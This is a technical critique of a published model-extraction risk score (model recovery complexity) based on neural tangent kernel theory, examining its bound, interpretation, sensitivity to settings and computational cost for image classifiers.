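Zhang and colleagues' published theorem has Q in the complexity term where the argument above gives √Q + 1. The square root and the added 1 both matter, but the square root matters more.

In their proof, Zhang and colleagues correctly find that the squared norm of the exact copy is Q, but then state that the norm of any optimal solution is at most Q, when it should be at most √Q. Harutyunyan and colleagues make the same slip in the wording of their proof, although their proposition correctly uses the squared norm.

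The distillation paper is also inconsistent about the square root. Its theorem for two classes has √Q + 1, but its theorem for many classes has Q + 1. The proof for many classes ends by referring to the reasoning for two classes, which would give √Q + 1 again. Harutyunyan's doctoral dissertation, *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* (2023), repeats both theorems unchanged.

The theorem is still true with Q + 1. When Q is greater than 1, Q is larger than √Q, so the bound is weaker than it could be. When Q is 1 or less, √Q rounded up to a whole number is 1, which is no more than Q + 1.

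Without the "+1" there is no such protection, and a change of scale shows that the published version cannot be right. If all the victim's outputs are divided by 1,000, the label the victim gives each input does not change. With the same assumed values as before and an untrained network that outputs zero everywhere, the surrogate's outputs also shrink by a factor of 1,000, so γ = 0.001 now gives the same margin term as γ = 1 did before. The norm √Q falls from 10 to 0.01, so √Q/γ stays at 10 and the complexity term stays at 57. But Q falls from 100 to 0.0001, so Q/γ falls from 100 to 0.1 and the published complexity term falls from 566 to 0.57.

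Dividing by a larger number would bring the published term arbitrarily close to zero. If the surrogate fitted the training inputs exactly and γ was below the smallest margin, the margin term would also be zero. The theorem would then guarantee a nearly perfect copy of any victim, even one that assigned labels at random, which no attacker could copy on new inputs. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that shrinking the targets alone cannot bring their bound close to zero, because γ has to shrink too.

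The "+1" is less fundamental, since it comes only from rounding up to a whole number. If the list of values for M went up in steps of 0.01, the rounding would add at most 0.01. The list would be 100 times as long, so each entry would get a smaller share of δ, which affects only the logarithm in the confidence term. With 50,000 inputs, M_0 = 1 and δ = 5%, the confidence term would rise from 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points.

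The table compares the factors for a large and a small value of Q.

| Version | Factor in the complexity term | Q = 100 | Q = 0.0035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation theorem, two classes | √Q + 1 | 11 | 1.06 |
| Distillation theorem, many classes | Q + 1 | 101 | 1.0035 |
| Extraction theorem as published | Q | 100 | 0.0035 |
| Square root kept, steps of 0.01 | √Q + 0.01 | 10.01 | 0.069 |

The published extraction theorem is too pessimistic for large Q and too optimistic for small Q. In the small-Q case here, it is too optimistic by a factor of about 20, even compared with the finer list. Small Q is the relevant case because every score that Zhang and colleagues report is below 0.14, although they calculate the scores from a sample of images and an adjusted kernel. It is also the only case in which the bound could fall below 1 with the assumed values.

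Taking the square root of positive numbers doesn't change their order, so the error doesn't affect an owner who uses Q only to rank models. It does undermine the published formula as a bound.

### Which copies the bound covers

Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for "every function" that the kernel can build, but the proof covers only functions whose norm is within the limit. Adding a parameter change at right angles to all the training gradients would leave the outputs of the attacker's best surrogate on the training inputs unchanged, along with every term in the bound, but could completely change its answers on new inputs. Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid this by stating their theorems only for solutions of the penalised problem. An attacker who trains differently might do better or worse than those solutions, and the bound would not apply.

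The theorem also treats the training inputs as a random sample drawn independently of the victim, which is the function the surrogate is learning. Harutyunyan and colleagues meet this condition in their distillation result by assuming a fixed teacher. Zhang and colleagues' attacker breaks it by querying inputs that the victim was trained on. In an extreme case, a victim might memorise the correct labels of its training images and answer "fox" to everything else. A surrogate trained only on those images could match the victim on all of them and never learn to answer "fox" to other images.

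In the linearised theory, ordinary gradient descent moves the victim's parameters only along the training gradients. An attacker who starts from the same parameters and matches the victim on all the training inputs will therefore find the same parameter change. With a vanishingly small penalty, the copy is exact and the fidelity gap is zero, whatever the value of Q.

Real copies are not exact. A surrogate of ResNet20, a small image classifier, disagreed with it on 18.65% of CIFAR-10 test images. The disagreement must come from what the idealised theory leaves out, such as randomness in training and parameters that move too far for the straight-line approximation. The bound makes more sense for an attacker with fresh inputs from the same source as the training data, because the independence condition holds and the theory does not predict a perfect copy in that case.

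### Bounding the surrogate's errors

Zhang and colleagues' other theorem concerns the surrogate's generalisation error, the rate at which its labels differ from the true ones on new inputs:

surrogate's error ≤ fidelity gap + victim's error

The theorem restates the earlier point that accuracy and fidelity can differ by no more than the victim's error rate. It holds for any two classifiers on any set of test inputs, and its proof does not require kernels.

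We can check the theorem against Zhang and colleagues' results for individual models. CelebA, in the last row, contains photographs of celebrities' faces, which Zhang and colleagues sort into eight classes.

| Victim | Fidelity gap | Victim's error | Upper bound (sum) | Surrogate's measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 18.65% | 9.06% | 27.71% | 19.73% |
| DenseNet201, CIFAR-10 | 10.31% | 5.15% | 15.46% | 10.74% |
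| LeViT-384, CIFAR-10 | 27.45% | 16.00% | 43.45% | 27.70% |
| LeViT-128, CelebA | 27.18% | 32.77% | 59.95% | 29.21% |

For ResNet20, the bound is 0.1865 + 0.0906, or about 0.277, while the measured error is 0.197. The bound is higher because it counts every disagreement as a mistake by the surrogate, which assumes that the surrogate is never right where the victim is wrong. This assumption fails badly on CelebA, where the surrogate made fewer errors than the victim.

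By the same rule, the surrogate's error is at least the fidelity gap minus the victim's error. For ResNet20, this lower limit is 9.59%.

These checks use measured fidelity gaps, which the owner can get only by running an attack. To predict the surrogate's error without an attack, the owner would have to replace the measured gap with its theoretical bound. With the assumed values, the upper bound on the surrogate's error would be 57 plus the victim's error, which is again uninformative.

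### What an upper bound on the gap means for the owner

An upper bound on the fidelity gap guarantees the attacker a minimum fidelity. If the gap is at most 20%, the attacker can count on a fidelity of at least 80% and may achieve much more. A low bound would therefore prove that the model is easy to copy. An owner can't conclude from a high bound that the model is hard to copy, because a bound of 57 is consistent with both a gap of 90% and a perfect copy.

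Zhang and colleagues interpret the complexity term to mean that "a more complex victim model leads to a large fidelity gap", but the theorem shows only that a more complex victim has a higher upper limit on its gap. If the bound is 30% for model A and 60% for model B, the true gaps might still be 25% for A and 5% for B, which would make B much easier to copy.

Complex victims may still be harder to copy in practice, but showing this requires evidence from attacks on real models. To prove a model safe, its owner would need a lower bound on the attacker's error, which requires a different kind of theorem.

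## Reducing the bound to a single score

An owner can't easily use the full bound on the fidelity gap as a risk score. Its margin term depends on a surrogate, and training one means running the attack that the score is supposed to replace. Using the victim's own margins instead would ignore the errors real surrogates make even on their training inputs.

The owner must also choose γ, and this choice can change which model looks riskier. Suppose that every training margin is 2 for model A and 5 for model B, and that their complexity terms are 0.8/γ and 1.5/γ. Ignoring the small confidence term, the bounds at γ = 1 are 0.8 for A and 1.5 for B, because every margin is above γ. At γ = 4, all of A's margins are below γ, so its bound rises to 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, while B's falls to about 0.38.

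Then there is the cost of the kernel matrix, which Zhang and colleagues put at over 1,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10.

### Model recovery complexity

Zhang and colleagues keep one factor of the complexity term and discard the rest of the bound. They call this factor model recovery complexity (MRC):

MRC = Δ_v^T Θ^-1 Δ_v

MRC is the quantity Q in the bound, the supervision complexity of the victim's change in output during training. It does not depend on the surrogate or γ, so an owner can compute it from the victim and its training inputs. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low MRC as a sign of high extraction risk.

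The owner still has to compute the kernel matrix, which takes a lot of computation, and now also has to invert it. In practice, Zhang and colleagues compute the score from a small sample of the training inputs. For some networks, sampling would be necessary even with unlimited computing power, because a kernel matrix can be inverted only if it has no more rows than the network has parameters. The full CIFAR-10 matrix has 500,000 rows, but ResNet20 has only 272,474 parameters, so the matrix has no inverse. Harutyunyan and colleagues define the supervision complexity as infinite in this case, so ResNet20 would have an infinite score on the full training set.

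Some of the discarded parts make no difference to a ranking of models trained on the same data, but others do.

| Discarded part | Does it differ between models trained on the same data? | Can dropping it change their order? |
|---|---|---|
| Margin term | Yes | Yes |
| Square root of the kernel's trace, √Tr(Θ) | Yes | Yes |
| The factor 4K/(γN) | No, if γ is the same for all | No |
| Square root of Q, and the added 1 | The same operation for all | No |
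| Confidence term | Slightly | Only if the models are nearly tied |

The confidence term depends on the model only through M_0, which is inside a logarithm. With 50,000 inputs and δ = 5%, raising M_0 from 1 to 1,000 would add only about 1.3 percentage points.

Without the margin term, MRC can rank two models in the opposite order from the full bound. If the kernels of models A and B have the same trace, A has the lower MRC and so counts as easier to copy. But if the owner chooses the best γ for each model, just under 2 for A and just under 5 for B, the bound is about 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, which guarantees the attacker a better copy of B. Zhang and colleagues partly make up for the missing margin term with a second score, the victim's accuracy.

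### A two-point example

Take a network with one output and two training inputs, and suppose that its kernel matrix is:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 2 |

The inverse has 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere. If training changed the victim's two outputs by a and b, then:

MRC = (2/3)(a² − ab + b²)

The MRC is 2/3 for a change of (1, 1) and 2 for a change of (1, −1), so the victim that moved the two similar inputs together counts as easier to copy.

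With more inputs, the same thing happens along the kernel's eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. The amount of stretch is the eigenvalue, which is 3 for the eigenvector (1, 1) and 1 for (1, −1). To compute the MRC, the owner can split the output change into parts along the eigenvectors, divide the squared length of each part by its eigenvalue and add the results. Output changes of (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a squared length of 2, so their MRCs are 2/3 and 2. A change of (1, 0) has a squared length of only 1, but half of that lies along (1, −1), so its MRC is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3, the same as for (1, 1).

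MRC also depends on the size of the output change. A victim whose outputs changed by (0.5, −0.5) has an MRC of 0.5, which is lower than the 2/3 for (1, 1). If the untrained outputs were zero, this victim assigns the same labels as the one that changed by (1, −1), but with less confidence. By MRC, it is therefore the easiest of the three to copy, even though its function fits the kernel badly. The margin term in the full bound would offset this reduction, but MRC has no such term.

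### Is MRC a distance?

Zhang and colleagues first describe MRC as the size of the changes in the victim's outputs, measured in the kernel's feature space. They then wrongly describe it as the "distance" between the victim's parameter change and the surrogate's, so that a small value would mean a close copy.

The reduction starts from a sound result about distillation in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019), which studied linear classifiers with two classes. Such a classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight and chooses the class from the sign of the total. The student starts with all its weights at zero and trains on the teacher's probabilities. Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the student's weights, so the weights are always a combination of those inputs. Phuong and Lampert proved that a student with at least as many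 training inputs as features recovers the teacher's weights exactly. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so an attacker could copy a linear classifier of such images exactly with 3,072 suitable queries.

With fewer inputs, the student learns the projection of the teacher's weights onto the space those inputs span, which is the closest it can get to the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks* (Ji and Zhu, 2020) extends this result to linearised networks, where gradients take the place of inputs. If the victim's parameter change is d and P is the matrix that projects onto the span of the gradients at the queried inputs, the surrogate's parameter change is Pd.

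Zhang and colleagues correctly show that MRC equals d^T P d. But projecting a vector twice has the same effect as projecting it once, so d^T P d is the squared length of Pd. It measures how far the surrogate moved from its starting point. Pd and the remainder d − Pd are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem:

squared distance between victim and surrogate = ‖d‖² − MRC

Suppose that the victim's parameter change is d = (3, 4).

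| Directions covered by the attacker's queries | Surrogate's parameter change | MRC | Squared distance from the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First axis only | (3, 0) | 9 | 16 |
| Both axes | (3, 4) | 25 | 0 |

The kernel formula gives the same scores. A query with gradient (1, 0) has an output change of 3 and a kernel value of 1, so the MRC is 3²/1 = 9. A second query, with gradient (0, 1), adds 4²/1 = 16.

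For a fixed victim, a higher MRC therefore means a closer copy. Ji and Zhu had already used the same expression this way. They showed that its square root, divided by the length of d, is the cosine of the angle between the student's parameter change and the full change to be recovered. In the example, adding the second query raises the cosine from 3/5 to 1 and reduces the angle from 53 degrees to zero.

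The scores that Zhang and colleagues publish also contradict the distance interpretation. They computed MRC for 16 models on each of five datasets, with several sample sizes. More inputs bring the surrogate closer to the victim, so if MRC measured distance, it should fall as the sample grows. Instead, it rose between the smallest and largest samples in 77 of the 80 cases. The exceptions are the three DenseNets on CIFAR-100. Adding inputs can never lower the exact MRC, so these exceptions must come from approximations in the calculation.

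Zhang and colleagues also use the distance interpretation to explain why attackers benefit from choosing their queries. With 400 CIFAR-10 images, choosing half with the largest margins and half with the smallest gave a lower MRC than choosing at random for 11 of the 16 models. They conclude that images chosen this way bring the surrogate closer to the victim. But by the equation above, a lower MRC for the same victim means that the surrogate is further away, so these scores don't explain why choosing queries carefully may help an attacker.

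Subtracting MRC from ‖d‖² to get the true distance would not help an owner rank models against the worst-case attacker. In the linearised theory, that attacker's copy is exact, so the distance is zero for every victim.

Even a correct distance between parameters would be a poor guide to fidelity. Phuong and Lampert distinguish closeness in weights from closeness in predictions. For example, if a linear classifier has weights (3, 4), a copy with weights (6, 8) is 5 units away but assigns the same label to every input. A copy with weights (3, 0) is only 4 units away, but its weight vector is at an angle of about 53° to the original's. If inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the two classifiers disagree on 53/180, or about 30%, of them. Phuong and Lampert therefore base their bound on angles, as do Ji and Zhu.

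### What a low score can mean

Only the interpretation based on size still holds. MRC is the squared norm of the smallest function that reproduces the victim's output changes on the scored inputs. A low MRC means the victim's behaviour is simple for a network with that kernel, like the (1, 1) change in the two-point example. The attacker's best solution then has a small norm too, so a surrogate that matches the victim on the queried inputs is more likely to match it elsewhere.

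This is a reason to expect models with a low MRC to be easier to copy, but a weaker reason to expect models with a high MRC to be harder to copy. Harutyunyan and colleagues cite a warning by Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) that bounds based on the norm of the learned function can fail to explain why kernel methods generalise well from noisy labels. A function that fits wrong labels has to be complicated and have a large norm, but it can still be accurate on new inputs. A victim with a high MRC might likewise be easy to copy on ordinary inputs if most of its complexity comes from a few odd training examples.

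What counts as simple also depends on the architecture. Two networks can produce identical outputs on every training input and still have different scores, because each has its own kernel.

### The kernel's scale

Kernels can differ in ways unrelated to how well they suit the task. Doubling every entry in the two-point kernel leaves the relative similarity of the inputs unchanged but halves the scores, from 2/3 and 2 to 1/3 and 1.

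An engineer could change the scale by accident. Suppose a program stores every parameter at half its value and doubles it before use. The network computes the same function and trains in the same way if the engineer divides the learning rate by four. But each gradient is twice as large, so the kernel's entries are four times as large and the MRC falls to a quarter of its previous value. An owner who compared the two versions would conclude that one was much easier to copy, although an attacker would see no difference between them.

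Kernel scale can also differ naturally between architectures, since each kernel entry is a sum over all the parameters and some networks have over a hundred times as many as others. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate for LeViT-384 had a fidelity about 9 percentage points lower than the surrogate for ResNet20, even though LeViT-384's lower MRC (0.00131, compared with 0.00353) implied that it would be easier to copy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that NTK theory doesn't capture the large differences between LeViT and the other architectures. Kernel scale may be part of the problem, but they don't report the traces needed to check.

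The full bound doesn't have this weakness because it multiplies √MRC by the square root of the trace. Doubling the kernel halves MRC and doubles the trace, so the product stays the same. Harutyunyan and colleagues use this product as a measure in its own right, which they call the adjusted supervision complexity. With the victim's output change as the target and n scored inputs, it is:

√(MRC × Tr(Θ)) / n

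In the two-point example the trace is 4, so the adjusted score is √(2/3 × 4)/2 ≈ 0.82 for a change of (1, 1) and √(2 × 4)/2 ≈ 1.41 for (1, −1). Doubling the kernel raises the trace to 8 and leaves both scores unchanged.

The adjusted score also has a reference point of 1, which is the score for both changes under a kernel that treats the two inputs as unrelated, with equal diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. A score of 0.82 therefore means that the similarity between inputs helps the attacker, and a score of 1.41 means that it hinders the attacker. An owner can't tell which is the case from a raw MRC of 0.00353.

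The adjusted score still depends on the size of the victim's outputs. To compare targets of different softness, Harutyunyan and colleagues also divide it by the length of the target vector. The table below instead uses the root-mean-square output change, which differs only by a constant factor when the number of inputs is fixed.

| Score | Change (1, 1) | Change (1, −1) | Change (0.5, −0.5) | Change (1, −1), kernel doubled |
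|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRC | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Adjusted | 0.82 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Adjusted, divided by output size | 0.82 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Only the last version gives the same score to the three victims that assign the same labels. Dividing by the output size has roughly the same effect as setting γ in proportion to the victim's outputs, so it restores a little of what was lost by dropping the margin term. But the resulting score can't distinguish a victim with a few tiny margins from one whose margins are all large.

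The adjusted score requires no extra kernel computation, because the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. However, Harutyunyan and colleagues used it to compare training targets for a given network, not to rank victim models by extraction risk. They also computed it on 4,096 test images, because a network's kernel becomes aligned with its training labels as it trains. If an owner scores a trained model on its own training images, as Zhang and colleagues do, the model's function may look simpler than it would on new images.

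### Judging the score by experiment

The theorem proves the whole bound but guarantees nothing about a single factor taken from it. Even the whole bound is only an upper limit on the fidelity gap. The theorem suggests that models with a low MRC are easier to copy, but this is therefore still a hypothesis, which only attacks on real models can test. The adjusted score keeps more of the theorem, but its link to how easily a model can be copied also has to be tested this way.

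Other hypotheses could use related quantities, such as kernel-target alignment, which Cristianini and colleagues introduced in 2001 and Harutyunyan and colleagues mention. It uses the kernel itself in place of its inverse. In the two-point example, it is 6 for a change of (1, 1) and 2 for (1, −1), so a high alignment means a simple function. It is easier to compute because the owner doesn't have to invert a matrix.

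Ji and Zhu propose a measure called data inefficiency, which is based on how fast √MRC grows as the student receives more examples. If this norm levels off, the student has learned nearly everything there is to learn, and if it keeps growing, the student is still learning from each new example. They take logarithms before comparing sample sizes, which cancels the scales of the outputs and the kernel. In their experiments, data inefficiency fell as the sample grew for a smooth target function, but stayed at about 0.8 for labels with random signs.

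A rough check against Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 scores does not support the idea that fast growth means a model is hard to copy. Between 200 and 400 samples, √MRC grew roughly as the sample size to the power 0.90 for DenseNet201, the easiest of the 16 models to copy, but only to the power 0.52 for LeViT-128, the hardest. The check is not a fair test, though, because Zhang and colleagues chose images with extreme margins, while Ji and Zhu's measure averages over random samples.

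An owner can compute all these scores from the same kernel matrix and output changes, then see which one best ranks a set of models they have attacked. They should confirm the choice on other models. With only three models to rank, there is about an even chance that at least one of four independent scores unrelated to risk would get the order exactly right.

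## Computing the score on a real network

To compute model recovery complexity (MRC), an owner needs the trained victim model, its training data and a copy of its parameters from before training. That copy is easy to lose, but without it the owner can't measure how much training changed the model's outputs.

### The procedure

Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm with three settings: the number of training samples L, the difficulty ratio η and the eigenvalue threshold q. The owner works through these steps:

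1. Run the trained model on the training set and record each sample's margin, the gap between the score for its label and the highest score for any other label.
2. Choose L samples, taking a share η from those with the largest margins and the rest from those with the smallest.
3. For each chosen sample and each class, compute the gradient of the trained model's output with respect to all its parameters.
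4. Take the inner product of every pair of gradients to build the kernel matrix Θ.
5. Find the matrix's eigenvalues, raise any that are below q to q, and rebuild the matrix.
6. Subtract the class probabilities before training from those after training to get the output change Δ.
7. Compute Δ^T Θ^-1 Δ with the rebuilt matrix.

By default, L is 400 and both η and q are 0.5, so the sample contains the 200 easiest and the 200 hardest images. With ten classes, the matrix has 4,000 rows. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Zhang and colleagues use 40 images. This keeps the matrix the same size but leaves at least 60 classes without an image. With 1,000 classes, a matrix of that size would have room for only four images.

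### Sampling by margin

Zhang and colleagues choose images with extreme margins because they conclude that easy and hard inputs both matter to an attacker, who first learns the rough boundaries between classes from easy inputs and then refines them with hard ones. They base this on two published attacks, JBDA and MAZE, which generate their own queries. When these attacks targeted a ResNet20, the average margin of the queries fell as the surrogates improved.

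This guess is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. The worst-case attacker in the theory sends every training image, so the order in which other attackers find useful queries doesn't affect the quantity the owner wants to approximate. A sample of extremes is also unrepresentative by design. The score generally rises with L, so owners should compare only scores computed with the same settings. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, it rises from 0.00106 at 100 samples to 0.00353 at 400.

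### Using the trained network's kernel

A real network's kernel changes during training, unlike the constant kernel in the theory. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute the kernel after training, when it should have settled, citing a finding by Mok and colleagues (2022) that most of the change happens early.

This breaks the exact link between MRC and the victim's parameter change. If training moves θ from 3 to 4 in the earlier model with one parameter θ and output θ², the squared parameter change is 1 and the output rises by 7. The gradient is 6 before training and 8 after, so MRC is 7²/6² ≈ 1.36 with the initial kernel and 7²/8² ≈ 0.77 with the trained one.

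How far a real network's kernel moves during training depends on the network's shape. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, trained convolutional networks with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 channels per layer to tell aeroplanes from frogs. The kernel generally rotated further during training when the network had more layers relative to its channels. This happened even in networks whose initial kernels hardly varied from one random initialisation to another, so low variation across initialisations doesn't guarantee that the kernel will stay nearly fixed during training.

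In networks with few layers relative to their channels, the kernel kept roughly the same direction, but its size changed by an amount about equal to the original size. Changing only the kernel's size alters MRC but not the adjusted score.

Zhang and colleagues' scores also vary with depth and width. On CIFAR-10, MRC rises from 0.00353 to 0.00736 as ResNets go from 20 to 44 layers, and falls from 0.00350 to 0.00135 as 22-layer WideResNets become four times as wide. A high score might therefore partly reflect a kernel that has moved far, as well as a victim that is complicated to copy. This is only a possibility, because Matveev and colleagues tested one task, using plain convolutional networks without the skip connections that ResNets have.

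The kernel may not settle at all. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, studied networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. They proved that in fully connected networks and a simplified kind of residual network, the kernel moves away from its theoretical value as training continues indefinitely, however wide the network is. This happens because larger outputs keep lowering the loss, so the parameters never stop growing.

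Zhang and colleagues trained their victim models with cross-entropy, making 400 passes through the data for LeViT models and 200 for the others. The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect after so many passes, but an owner can measure it by computing the score at several points late in training.

Researchers can partly correct the theory for networks of finite width. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) uses methods from quantum field theory to calculate such corrections for multilayer perceptrons, but these have neither the convolutions of a ResNet nor the attention layers of a LeViT. The owner of a network like those Zhang and colleagues tested therefore has to rely on experiments.

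### Probabilities instead of logits

The theory measures the change in the victim's logits. Zhang and colleagues use probabilities instead to keep the score stable, since logits can keep growing throughout training. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that the logit version is ill-defined for hard labels, because a model can give one class a probability of exactly 1 only if its logits are infinite.

Suppose a ten-class model's preferred logit exceeds each of the other nine by 5, which gives that class a probability of about 94.3%. Doubling the lead to 10 doubles the logit change but raises the probability only to 99.96%, so extra training has little effect on Δ once the model is confident.

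However, the published formula for the kernel uses gradients of the logits, while the output change is measured in probabilities, so the result is no longer the squared norm of either the logit change or the probability change. Using gradients of the probabilities would restore consistency, but those gradients nearly vanish when a probability is close to 0 or 1. An owner who uses someone else's code should check which gradients it computes.

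### Small eigenvalues

Because MRC divides by the kernel's eigenvalues, tiny ones can dominate the score. Suppose two images are almost identical under the kernel:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Image 2 | 0.999 | 1 |

The eigenvalues are 1.999 and 0.001. If training changed the outputs by 0.4 and 0.3, the change has a squared length of 0.25, of which 0.245 lies along the first eigenvector and 0.005 along the second. The threshold q then has a large effect:

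| Threshold q | Part from first eigenvector | Part from second eigenvector | MRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 5.00 | 5.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

Without a threshold, 2% of the output change accounts for 98% of the score, and a small numerical error in the second eigenvalue would change the score completely. At q = 5, both eigenvalues are replaced, so the score depends only on the size of the output change and not on the similarity between the images.

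Because q is a fixed number, it also affects some networks more than others. A threshold of 0.5 might replace most of one network's eigenvalues and none of another's, just because the second has larger gradients. Setting q as a fixed fraction of the average eigenvalue would avoid this.

Zhang and colleagues report that 18.75% of their matrices were positive definite (had only positive eigenvalues) at q = 0.05, compared with 87.5% at q = 0.5 and 93.75% at q = 5. With one matrix for each of the 16 models, these percentages equal 3, 14 and 15 matrices. These counts are odd because raising every small eigenvalue to a positive number should make all 16 matrices positive definite.

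Rounding error is a likely explanation. In single precision, the default in PyTorch, which they used, numbers near 10 million are spaced 1 apart. If a matrix has eigenvalues that large, rounding can erase a threshold of 0.05 or even 0.5 when the matrix is rebuilt. Matveev and colleagues trained their networks in single precision but switched to double precision to find the eigenvalues.

An owner can also skip the rebuilding and add up the contributions directly:

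MRC ≈ Σ (v_i^T Δ)² / max(λ_i, q)

Here λ_i is an eigenvalue and v_i is its eigenvector, scaled to length 1. No term can be negative, whatever the rounding error.

The published scores are also surprisingly small. If an untrained ten-class model gives every class 10% and the trained model gives one class 100%, the probability change for one image has a squared length of 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9. The 200 easiest images alone would then contribute about 180. For ResNet20's score to be as low as 0.00353, less than one part in 100,000 of that total could lie along eigenvectors whose eigenvalues had been raised to 0.5. The kernel might suit the victim that well, or the code might rescale the score in a step missing from the algorithm. Owners' scores may therefore not match the published ones in size.

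### How much the settings matter

Zhang and colleagues varied L, η and q on CIFAR-10 and measured how strongly MRC correlated with fidelity within each architecture family. For the four LeViT models, the Pearson correlation strengthened from −0.75 at L = 100 to −0.95 at L = 400, and the Kendall correlation from −0.33 to −1.0. For the three ResNets, the Pearson correlation was +0.20 at η = 0, which is the wrong sign, and −0.995 at η = 1.

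The table below converts their results into the number of pairs that MRC ordered correctly, counting ties as failures. A score unrelated to risk would get about half right.

| Setting | ResNet (3 pairs) | WideResNet (15) | DenseNet (3) | LeViT (6) | Total (27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 3 | 14 | 2 | 6 | 25 |
| L = 100 | 1 | 15 | 2 | 4 | 22 |
| L = 200 | 3 | 14 | 3 | 5 | 25 |
| η = 0 | 1 | 15 | 3 | 4 | 23 |
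| η = 0.25 | 2 | 14 | 3 | 4 | 23 |
| η = 0.75 | 3 | 14 | 2 | 6 | 25 |
| η = 1 | 3 | 14 | 2 | 4 | 23 |
| Random samples | 1 | 14 | 2 | 4 | 21 |
| q = 0.05 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 5 | 22 |
| q = 5 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 20 |

MRC beats chance at every setting, and no setting is best for every family. The default settings do as well as any, but Zhang and colleagues tested them on the same models they used to justify them, which gives the defaults an advantage. Choosing samples by margin gains four pairs over choosing them at random, though that comparison used only one random sample.

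The CIFAR-10 results only weakly support Zhang and colleagues' claims that a larger L gives a more accurate score and that 100 samples are enough for simple networks such as ResNets. At L = 100, the three ResNets score 0.00106, 0.00101 and 0.00106, too close to rank them. The WideResNets do slightly better at L = 100 than at L = 400. The perfect LeViT ranking at L = 400 depends on scores of 0.00131 and 0.00130 for two models whose fidelities differ by half a percentage point.

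They also cite small samples to explain why MRC ranked two families badly on other datasets, LeViT on FashionMNIST and DenseNet on CelebA. But in their own results, these rankings don't improve as the sample size L rises from 100 to 400. At every sample size, MRC gets one of six LeViT pairs and one of three DenseNet pairs right.

The results for η are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues describe η in two opposite ways. In the algorithm, η is the share of samples with the largest margins, which are the easy ones. In the notes to their results, a large η means more hard samples. An owner who wanted η = 1 but got η = 0 would rank only one of the three ResNet pairs correctly instead of all three. The owner has to check the code to see which meaning applies. The default of 0.5 is safe either way because it takes equal numbers of easy and hard samples.

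### What the calculation costs

The number of kernel entries grows with the square of the number of samples. Using 400 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images cuts the number of entries by a factor of 15,625, so the owner avoids the 1,000 or more GPU hours that the full kernel would take.

The score that took 269 seconds to compute, against 2,980 for a simple attack, must be for LeViT-384, the only network of that size in the experiments. That calculation used L = 100, at which the score ranks the LeViT family poorly. If the time grows with the square of L, the score would take about 1,076 seconds at L = 200 and 4,304 at L = 400, which is longer than the attack. Zhang and colleagues' chart of running times extends to 25,000 seconds, which suggests that some calculations took hours. For large networks, the default score may therefore take longer to compute than the simplest attack takes to run, and the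 attack would give the owner an actual fidelity.

Better software can reduce the computation needed. *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz, 2022) presents two faster ways to compute the exact kernel. One avoids multiplying complete lists of gradients, and the other exploits the repeated structure within each layer. On the same hardware as an earlier study, the methods could handle a convolutional network with at least 256 times as many parameters. The code is publicly available.

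A common shortcut, the pseudo-NTK, uses the gradient of one logit, or of the sum of all the logits, instead of a separate gradient for each class. With 400 images, the matrix then has 400 rows regardless of the number of classes. But Novak and colleagues warn that this makes the kernel a poorer guide to how well a network trains and generalises, and nobody has shown that it preserves a ranking by MRC.

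The owner can also avoid building the matrix. Harutyunyan and colleagues multiply a kernel by a vector using one backward and one forward pass of differentiation, without storing the kernel. If the owner adds q to every eigenvalue instead of raising only the small ones, a standard iterative solver can find the score from a series of such products, but it may converge slowly when the eigenvalues differ greatly in size. *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws* (2025) found that common approximations based on random sampling tend to be highly inaccurate for a different quantity, the logarithm of these matrices' determinant. An owner should first test any shortcut against the exact calculation on a small network.

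### Checking the result

The exact MRC can't fall as the sample grows if the larger sample contains the smaller one, so a computed score that falls is a warning sign. With η = 0.5, the 40-image sample for CIFAR-100 should contain all 20 images of the smaller sample, yet DenseNet121's score falls from 0.00453 to 0.00009, a drop of 98%.

The threshold can't explain a fall that large. The larger of λ and q is between half their sum and their sum, so the score with a threshold is at least the score with q added to every eigenvalue, and at most twice that. The score with q added can't fall as the sample grows, so the score with a threshold can fall by at most half. Either the samples weren't nested or the calculation went wrong. A rebuilt matrix with negative eigenvalues could cause this, because its negative terms would cancel positive ones.

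This probable error makes MRC look better, because the fall gives by far the lowest scores to the three DenseNets, which are the easiest models to copy on CIFAR-100.

DenseNet201's scores are erratic on other datasets too:

| Dataset | Smallest sample | Middle sample | Largest sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (L = 100, 200, 400) | 0.00037 | 0.00052 | 0.00181 |
| STL-10 (L = 100, 200, 400) | 0.00233 | 0.00484 | 0.02563 |
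| FashionMNIST (L = 100, 200, 400) | 0.00049 | 0.00076 | 0.00076 |
| CelebA (L = 100, 200, 400) | 0.01107 | 0.01437 | 0.01891 |
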